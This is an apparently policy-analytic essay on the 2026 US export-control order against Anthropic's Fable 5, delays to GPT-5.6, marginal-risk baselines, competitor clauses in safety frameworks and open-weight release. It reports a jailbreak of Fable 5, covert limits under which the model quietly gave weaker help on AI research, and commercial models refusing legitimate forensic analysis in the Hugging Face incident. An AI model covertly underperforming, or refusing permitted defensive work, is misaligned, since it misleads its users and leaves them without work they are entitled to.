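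### Comparing a withdrawal with a delay

The government took away existing access to Fable 5 and delayed expected access to GPT-5.6. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. If reliance on a model makes withdrawing it harder than delaying it, the Fable 5 order should have met more opposition, needed more force, and perhaps ended sooner than the GPT-5.6 delay.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
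| Public access beforehand | Three days | None |
| What the government used | An export-control order, with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Notice to the company | 90 minutes | Talks that began before 12 June |
| Stated end | None | "In the coming weeks" |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody had Fable 5; more than 100 US institutions got Mythos 5 back after 14 days | About 20 approved organisations |
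| Changes before public access | A new classifier and promises about future models | "Many changes", unspecified |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The Fable 5 order met much more opposition than the OpenAI delay, and it also took much more force. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours on 12 June without getting it to withdraw the model, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull it voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to delay its model when asked. This is what one would expect if releasing a model makes it harder for a company to reverse course. A company that delays a launch loses a few weeks of sales, while one that recalls a product has to apologise to its customers and explain what was wrong with it.

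But the two companies were in different positions. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and had just watched a rival lose its best model overnight. That alone might have made it agree to a request that Anthropic, going first, had turned down. Anthropic also believed it had permission to sell Fable 5 and thought the jailbreak was trivial, so it might have resisted a last-minute delay just as firmly.

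The difference in legal instruments matters at least as much. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had consistently not treated remote use of software as an export, and a bill that would give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code, so calling each answer a release of technology is a considerable stretch. Some of the outcry over Fable 5 was about this use of export law, and lawyers would have raised the same objections to an order against an unreleased model.

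The order also treated people differently by nationality, which a delay for the whole public doesn't do. It had no stated end, so people who lost Fable 5 on 12 June didn't know whether they would get it back, whereas people waiting for GPT-5.6 knew OpenAI planned to release it within weeks.

The withdrawal lasted five days longer than the delay. If users' reliance on a released model created pressure to restore it, the withdrawal should have been shorter. This is only weak evidence against that effect, since Anthropic and the agencies had to work out from scratch what would count as a fix, and relations between them were poor. OpenAI had also built several layers of protection into GPT-5.6 before the preview, so officials were checking a finished product, while Anthropic had to train a new classifier during the dispute.

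The government first restored access to Mythos, the more dangerous model, for a list of institutions it trusted. The public waited four more days for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Officials seem to have started with users they could identify, since going by the number of people affected would have put Fable 5 first. The institutions on the list included companies and agencies that run critical infrastructure and were using Mythos to defend it, so officials may have given more weight to users' reliance on a model when losing access was itself a security risk.

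### Who objected to the Fable 5 order

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) described the shutdown as jarring for early users, because a leading model had never before gone offline on a government's orders while they were using it. The most concrete complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes drafting software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working in Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never recover the competitive ground it was losing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its argument rested more on expectation than on habit, since it had used Fable 5 for three days and feared falling behind companies that had something better.

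More than 100 security experts objected on different grounds in an open letter on 14 June that asked the government to lift the order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported. They thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. According to SC Media, they also argued that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which they didn't regard as an attack. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether anyone had already used the model.

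Four members of Congress, two from each party, came closer to the reliance argument when they wrote to Lutnick that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on frontier AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence and criteria the department had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access to Fable 5 could return, but they didn't ask the department to restore it.

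Foreign customers and governments were angry for a different reason. The order had shown them that Washington could cut them off overnight. The European Commission's spokesperson accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures shouldn't discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). French and Dutch politicians, including Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders, called for Europe to control its own AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). The trade body for European game developers concluded that the United States was no longer a reliable digital partner (Steininger, 2026, *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action*). The order even cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models for safety.

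GPT-5.6 provoked far less protest. OpenAI complained, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the White House for deciding privately, case by case, who gets the best models. One early tester, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, wrote that losing access had quickly begun to drive him insane. He was mostly joking, but his comment is a reminder that people can come to depend on a model before its public release.

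### Did the objections end the restrictions?

Nothing on the public record shows that the open letter, the congressional letter or the lawsuit helped end the order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. The letters and the lawsuit followed over the next few days, while the order stayed in force. Axios reported that the order ended after agency heads approved the changes to the safeguards one by one. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access was back, so no court decided whether the order was lawful or whether a customer's losses counted against it.

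Pressure may well have made the process faster. One source told Axios that Washington had held more meetings, and involved many more agencies, than anyone would expect for a single technical problem. The administration also had reason to hurry because it was trying to sell American AI systems to allies at the time. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the abrupt ban showed officials no longer cared about that strategy. When Mythos 5 returned, the Commerce Department's spokesperson boasted of having protected national security in "just two weeks", which suggests that officials felt pressure to move quickly.

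Reliance also worked against Anthropic, because a firm that needs its product on sale every day has a strong incentive to settle. The company had filed to go public, and Bove observes that open hostility from the government, or the risk that the government might switch off the models again, could hinder the offering. Anthropic trained a classifier to block behaviour that it still regarded as routine defensive work, and accepted that its customers would see more false alarms. It seems unlikely to have done this for safety alone.

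Commercial dependence on a model makes a recall painful, and it can also give the government leverage over the company. This weakens the lock-in argument, which treats such dependence purely as an obstacle to restriction. But the government has this leverage only if it is willing to carry out a recall, and its threat would be much less credible if hospitals and banks had used the model for a year.

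### Protests that worked

Protest changed a restriction on Fable 5 in the model's first two days, before the government became involved. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, which reports its safety tests, that Fable 5 would give weaker help with building frontier AI models without telling users. Users who asked about hacking or biology, by contrast, were told that another model was answering. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid speeding up reckless developers.

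Researchers and developers were furious within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of having access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the view that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

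The model had only just come out, so Lambert was describing as a loss something he had never had. Loss aversion predicts this reaction if people measure losses against what they expected. But the complaints were mostly about secrecy and unequal treatment, and Anthropic's concession matched them. The company promised to tell users when the limits applied but left the limits in place, at least for the time being.

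OpenAI gave way more completely over GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for over a year, from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did.

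The return of GPT-4o is the clearest case of reliance reversing a withdrawal. Users had grown attached to the model over many months, and OpenAI changed course because they complained. The case is a poor guide to dangerous models, however, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and would lose little by keeping it. In the terms of the earlier worked example, removing the model averted almost no harm, so almost any value that users placed on access would have outweighed it.

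The reversal was also temporary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that may have been hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but most users had moved to newer models, and those who hadn't were too few to change the decision. Reliance on one model fades if something better is available, and a developer can speed this up by giving notice and keeping the old model available during the change.

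### What reliance changed

In June 2026 the government had no licensing system, no tested legal power and no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was, yet it took one of the world's most capable models off the market within five hours of sending a letter. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the lock-in argument, in which customers' expectations stop officials from acting at all. Customers' reliance probably did make a voluntary withdrawal harder to get, since Anthropic refused a voluntary restriction on a released model while OpenAI accepted one on an unreleased model. The companies' different relations with the government could also explain this.

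Its effect on how long the restrictions lasted is unknown. Both restrictions were short, but officials had presented them as temporary, and each company was working from the start on changes that would let it release its model. Nobody tried to keep either model from the public permanently. A government that wanted to withhold a model for a year would face customers who had given up waiting, investors who had counted on the revenue, and rivals selling something similar. The June 2026 cases provide little evidence of how it would fare.

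Reliance on the models had the most visible influence on the form of the restrictions. After a complete shutdown upset so many people, the practical question became who could use the model and which of its abilities would be blocked. The government began by banning all foreigners and ended up allowing vetted partners to use Mythos 5 and everyone else to use a somewhat more cautious Fable 5, which is close to the arrangement Anthropic had chosen on 9 June. Customers got most of what they wanted, and the government got a stricter classifier, earlier access to future models and the option of imposing restrictions again.

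The order may also make later restrictions less effective. A European company that lost Fable 5 for 18 days has a reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps one whose models it can download and run itself. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for more European digital autonomy. If enough customers act on that advice, the next American order will disrupt them less, so they will have less reason to object. It will also achieve less, because more of them will be using models that the US government can't switch off.

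## Judging new models against those already available

A European company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it after an American shutdown, and so can an attacker. Restricting a model therefore protects people less if close substitutes are already available. The concept of marginal risk reflects this by counting only the danger that a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied it to models with open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons could not show how much risk these models added beyond that of older technology. They also thought that disagreements about the danger often arose because people had studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

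The argument for the test is that banning something anyone can already get imposes large burdens and prevents little harm. In the earlier worked example, marginal risk is H(1 − s), where H is the harm a model could do and s is the share of that harm people could do anyway. The test is a good guide to whether a single restriction would help.

Substitutes reduce the benefit of a new model as well as its danger, since honest users can switch too. If a model adds little risk because three others can do the same things, it probably lets hospitals do little that they couldn't do before. A ban would still do harm if users lost something besides ability. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and the spread of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, and an equally capable paid service wouldn't provide all of those.

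### How small steps add up

Suppose a model raises concern only if it is more than 20% more dangerous than the best one available. Suppose also that today's best model has a danger score of 100 and each release is 15% more dangerous than the last.

| Release | Danger | Rise over the previous model | Rise over today's model | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% | 15 |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% | 17 |
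| 3 | 152 | 15% | 52% | 20 |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% | 23 |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 101% | 26 |

If each new model is 15% more dangerous than those already available, five releases about double the danger, though no single release raises concern. A company that released the fifth model first would fail the test badly, but it could pass by reaching the same model through five smaller releases. This could also happen without anyone planning it, if five companies each released one model and each truthfully said that it had added only 15%.

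Part of the resulting leniency is justified, because banning a sixth model that merely matches the fifth prevents almost nothing. But the rule allowed a real increase in risk each time and then made it part of the next baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that allows no increase: a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under that principle, a moving baseline can only hold risk steady or lower it. For AI, the same rule would block any gain in dangerous ability that better safeguards didn't offset, which is why few people propose it.

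Judging each new model against those already available can let total risk grow through a series of small increases, which researchers often call the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines: a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a world that includes the most dangerous models already released. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline applied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some widely used models lack sufficient safeguards and could cause significant harm.

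### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest solution is to keep the baseline fixed. If regulators always compared new models with today's, the second release in the example would raise concern, at 32%. Eventually, though, every new model would exceed the limit, and regulators would again be banning models that add nothing to what people can download for free. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against. Measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2023 requires a comparison group working without newer AI, and those conditions become more artificial each year.

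A cumulative limit would let each release add a little until the total reached, say, 50%. In the example, the third release would cross it. Somebody would have to track the total across all developers, which no public body does now. The limit would also restrict whichever company came third, even though the first two had used up most of the allowance, so companies would have a reason to release early. Open-weight models could not be withdrawn to lower the total, so only better defences, such as repaired software or stocks of vaccines, could offset what they had added.

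Regulators could also limit the absolute increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports comparing risks with a baseline where AI worsens an existing danger, but only in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With a limit of 20 points per release, the fourth model would raise concern. Risk could still grow, though more slowly, because a developer could add 19 points with each release. The limit also requires an estimate of total harm, which is hard to make for rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that relative risk is easier to measure, which helps explain its popularity.

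The two comparisons are probably best used for different decisions. A fixed baseline can determine when a model needs serious testing, and marginal risk can then inform what to do about it. If a model is far above the fixed baseline but adds no risk beyond that of models already available, that is a reason to spend money on defences, even if withholding the model would be pointless.

### Competitor clauses in company rules

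Some developers include the comparison in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues found thirteen such frameworks in October 2025, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | Might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
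| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust its security levels if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
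| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model. It may then relax its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it. Under the same framework, OpenAI's safety reviewers must also consider other companies' deployments whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, without those three conditions. This second provision could matter more because it applies to every ordinary review. The company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

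Anthropic's position has changed several times. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version dropped that limit but promised that the company would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic bound itself even less in version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, points out that earlier versions had always said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

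In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the think tank GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it wouldn't keep, but they feared that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happened, one company's leniency would become a precedent for others.

These clauses permit a company to lower its safeguards but don't require it to. Still, they are the clearest documentary evidence that one release can loosen the rules for another. They also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the worst performer's, but a sufficiently reckless competitor could make that a very low standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an even worse version, in which each company includes the models it expects from its rivals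 in its baseline and behaves recklessly because it expects them to do the same.

The clauses rest on the idea that a second unsafe model adds little risk once the first is out. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. With accidents, the companies' reasoning is harder to defend, because the number of people harmed by bad medical advice grows with the number of users, whichever company gives it. If each unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two of them roughly double the risk.

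A company would also need to know its rival's abilities and safeguards fairly precisely. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold.

Marginal reasoning can fail even when everyone has perfect information. The online post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of three developers who each independently have an 80% chance, taken here as the chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls to 96%, so each can say that it adds only about three percentage points. Meta's definition has the same weakness, because if either of two models would be enough for an attack, neither is essential to it. Williams and colleagues compare this with a miner who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have caused it. Some courts hold every mine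 owner liable, although no single owner's precautions would have prevented the cancer.

### What Anthropic compared in June 2026

Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in its dispute with the US government over the Fable 5 jailbreak. It gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, all found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack.

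The comparison is persuasive on the narrow point that an attacker gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into doing what Haiku 4.5 does as well. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because it covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model. Success on tasks that every model can do doesn't show whether the method would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has. Anthropic said the method had exposed none of these abilities.

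Five of the eight weaker models that Anthropic named were its own, so its earlier releases made up much of the baseline for judging the new one. That did no harm here, because the work in question was routine for defenders. But Anthropic could have made the same argument even if releasing those earlier models had been a mistake.

The government was not satisfied, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour. When the classifier stops a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Judged by marginal risk, this part of the new safeguard achieved very little. The availability of older models with the same ability didn't prevent a restriction in this dispute, and the newest model ended up under tighter limits than they did.

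Comparison with existing models may have more influence in future. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale considers how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Scores on the first criterion change as existing tools improve. A jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's best hacking skills would have scored high in June 2026, but would score lower once widely available models had the same skills. This is sensible for engineers deciding what to fix first, but if governments used the scale to decide when to suspend a model, every capable release would make it harder to justify acting against the next.

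### Who has to wait when a model is withheld

Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, so each open release permanently raises the baseline, but a developer can still withhold a stronger model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on what its builders and governments choose to do, including whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Widespread access to earlier models evidently didn't prevent the pause, though it is too recent to show whether Anthropic can sustain it.

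How much a pause achieves depends on how quickly others catch up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Commey (2026) warns in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that these results cover only hacking and come partly from internal tests with no public breakdown by model. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, a figure cited by Özcan and colleagues. The two organisations measured different things, so their figures don't form a single trend, but neither suggests that a leading developer can rely on a lead of several years.

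Price also matters. The institute put the cost of a very long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are for the same amount of text and don't account for differences in success. Both cheaper models come from Chinese developers, whose releases American companies and regulators have little control over.

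The lag may understate how long withholding a model could delay competitors. It describes how quickly others matched models that were on sale, whose answers competitors could buy and train on. A model that only vetted partners can use is harder to copy this way, though a state agency might steal it.

Commey's paper turns these considerations into a model that compares four policies. A developer can keep an AI model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with almost none. The paper distinguishes three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for substitutes while access is restricted. Ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers and small security teams, can too, but they usually have fewer ways to get one. Opportunists attack only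 if the tool is easy to obtain.

The important variables are the rates at which the first two groups find a substitute. Commey sets these at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If λ is a group's rate and ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future, 0.35 a year, the discounted time that the group spends with the capability under restriction is

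A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would give both groups 1/ρ, or 2.86 years. Restriction delays both groups, so adversaries lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95. Opportunists, who have almost no other route, lose nearly all of the 2.86 years, which is the best argument for restriction in the model.

In Commey's model, social welfare is the benefit of access minus the harm and a one-off penalty for publishing something that nobody can take back. Harm grows more than proportionally as attackers' lead over defenders widens. Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

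| Policy | Welfare with the starting assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards, at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The units have no everyday meaning, and the shares are not probabilities. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument. Wider input ranges raise the share for controlled access to 32.3%, while narrower ones cut it to 7.7%. The order of the policies is therefore much less informative than the factors that change it. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries' substitutes go from slow to fast, and rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse goes from low to high.

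Past releases affect the calculation through the first of these variables, because each capable open model makes it easier to find a substitute for the next one. This weakens the case for withholding a later model, but the number of amateurs its release would newly equip matters more. The calculation treats each model separately, so it leaves out public expectations and precedent.

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which is questionable because a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day. The adversaries' advantage then depends on their other ways of getting substitutes, such as theft, and on how quickly each side can put the downloaded model to use. Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. A state agency can get that many processors more easily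 than a small hospital can.

A head start for defenders works only if they finish their repairs in time. Commey's formula for the chance that they do, before adversaries find a substitute and before public release, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start. With Commey's value of 2.5 for μ, even an unlimited head start succeeds only 72% of the time. A head start of nine weeks, the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, gives about 33%, and the 13 days between the limited and public releases of GPT-5.6 give 8%. Those two public versions had safeguards and stayed on their developers' servers, so defenders had more time in practice than these figures reflect. Even so, short previews look like weak protection unless the partners can work much faster than Commey assumes.

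### Companies that changed course on open weights

Meta had more reason than most developers to keep releasing open models, so its move away from them suggests that a habit of open release does not bind developers tightly. It had described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", and by August 2025 people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of its Llama models. Yet AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) records that Meta had by then delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, citing new safety concerns. Meta's reasons for openness had been partly commercial, as Commey notes, so its policy could change when the commercial advantage did.

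Reliance on Llama seems to have been little obstacle to Meta's change. Users still had the old models they had downloaded, and they could get newer open-weight models from other suppliers, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 160,000 modified versions. This made the change easier for Meta but less useful for safety.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. Before the release, it trained test copies for harmful purposes to see what misusers could do with them. It went ahead partly because the model was less capable than its closed ones, and it launched GPT-5 two days later. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. These companies could all revise their policies, but they can't take back the models already in circulation.

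By 2025, Meta and OpenAI had reached much the same position, releasing open weights for models behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a similar distinction for governance. Open releases that match the best closed models would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, while those well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

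That plan has the same defect as the 20% rule. If closed frontier models keep improving, the threshold for lighter treatment rises with them, and a model as capable as today's best could qualify for simplified evaluation in a year or two without being any safer. The framework's discussion of DeepSeek-R1 gives a reason for caution, because users can strip a model's protections after release, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. Requiring full testing of every model above a fixed level of ability would solve this, but it would also mean testing many models that add little.

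### The case for open weights at the frontier

The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary, argues that open models should match the best closed ones. Its author accepts that open models are easier to misuse and that developers can't withdraw them, but would permit powerful ones by default. In the author's view, governments should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. They should also consider how reliable the risk estimate is, because an alarming estimate can still be uncertain.

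A model's safeguards are only one obstacle to an attacker. Banks can block payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen or foreign one, whereas restricting one developer's weights hinders only people who would have used that developer's model.

The commentary's main concern is dependence. If the best AI becomes necessary for ordinary work and only a few companies have it, everyone else must rent it on those companies' terms. Users of a closed model have to trust its owner about hidden faults, what happens to their data, and whether the service will exist next month. People with the weights can inspect the model, adapt it to a local language or a medical speciality, and keep their records on site. The suspension of Fable 5, about nine months after the commentary, was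 a real example of the risk to continued service.

Commey adds a reason to distrust developers who prefer restriction. Controlled access protects their subscription income, their hold over customers and their supply of usage data, whether or not it makes anybody safer. A company that gains from withholding a model and doesn't bear the losses of the defenders it excludes may withhold too much. A company can also release too openly when doing so wins it market share and other people suffer the misuse.

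The best practical example in favour of openness is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. After AI agents broke into the company's systems, its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in the evidence as hostile. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

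This is a serious drawback of safeguards, but it offers only limited support for open release at the frontier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier, was good enough for that defence. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted model ready to run privately. A developer could supply such a model to known defenders without publishing its weights.

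The weakest part of the commentary is an outdated factual premise. In August 2025 its author thought that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities are far from negligible. The arguments about dependence, privacy and inspection don't rely on that premise and are as strong as ever, but they now have to outweigh a larger danger, at least for hacking.

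The commentary's proposals for managing that danger are modest enough that many supporters of restriction would accept them. Developers would pay for outside tests before release, show the results to government institutes, and write down why they decided to publish. Under the commentary's approach, a regulator who was still unsure after reading those documents would have to allow the release.

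## The burden of proof in law

When a regulator can't tell whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether it can be released. Under an approval rule, the developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Under a challenge rule, the developer may release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. The two rules lead to the same outcome when the evidence is clear, but to different outcomes for models that nobody yet understands well, which probably include most frontier models at release.

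A small change to the earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability that a release causes the harm H, and let V be the value of access. Ignoring substitutes and expectations, restriction is worthwhile if pH > V, or p > V/H. With H = 1,000 and V = 60, the government should restrict a model once the probability passes 6%. A court that had to find harm more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, would allow every model between 6% and 50%, even though restricting them would be worthwhile. With H = 100, the right threshold is 60%, and the same court would err only on models between 50% and 60%. An approval rule can make the opposite mistake. With H = 1,000 again, a rule requiring developers to get the probability below 1% would block models between 1% and 6% that were worth releasing.

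The choice of rule also affects how much anyone learns about a product's dangers. A developer facing a challenge rule gains little by looking hard for them, since the results could only help the other side. Under an approval rule, the developer has a reason to look, because missing evidence delays its product.

### How practice turns into a challenge rule

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 mostly formalised what companies were already doing. The accounting firm EY notes that on 5 May the government's testing centre, CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to models before release. The White House then shelved a first draft of the order after its own officials and the industry worried about the effect on innovation. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to Stocktwits' *Trump Signs Executive Order For Early Government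 Access To Advanced AI Models*. Industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows at most 30.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also bars interpreting the testing scheme as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes a White House post that described model oversight as "government overreach".

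American states have followed a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This doesn't prove that practice shaped the laws, because companies lobby for rules they can already meet, whether or not there is a history of open access.

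Older industries suggest that a permissive default can survive in law for decades, but that a single disaster can also end it within a year. When Congress passed a chemicals law in 1976, it let some 62,000 substances already in use stay on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to show an unreasonable risk before restricting one. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos for lack of sufficient justification, and Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016. American drug firms could also sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe, until a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 people in 1937 and led Congress to require evidence of safety before sale the next year.

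### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must prove what | To whom | By when | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Nobody; developers may offer a model for testing | National Security Agency, which classifies the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | No provision |
| Export-control order, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, that it had dealt with officials' concerns | Commerce Department and the testing agencies | No deadline | Both of the models it covered were already in use |
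| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | The developer, that an advanced model meets federal rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before deployment | Illegal to possess if they have a listed trait |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government, that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court | Before any block | A court could block their use |
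| EU AI Act, 2024 | The developer, that it has assessed and reduced the risks; the Commission, that a restriction is needed | European Commission | Duties began on 2 August 2025, with no prior approval | Two extra years to comply |

Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The 30-day period ends with the model's release to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. The order sets no consequence for an alarming result. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5.

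That put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The department made no public case that the model was dangerous, yet the company had to satisfy several agencies before they would let it back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, concluded in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that frontier companies now need explicit approval in practice, whatever the order says. On paper the United States had a very weak challenge rule, but a company on bad terms with the government faced something closer to an approval rule, and neither side knew what would count as passing.

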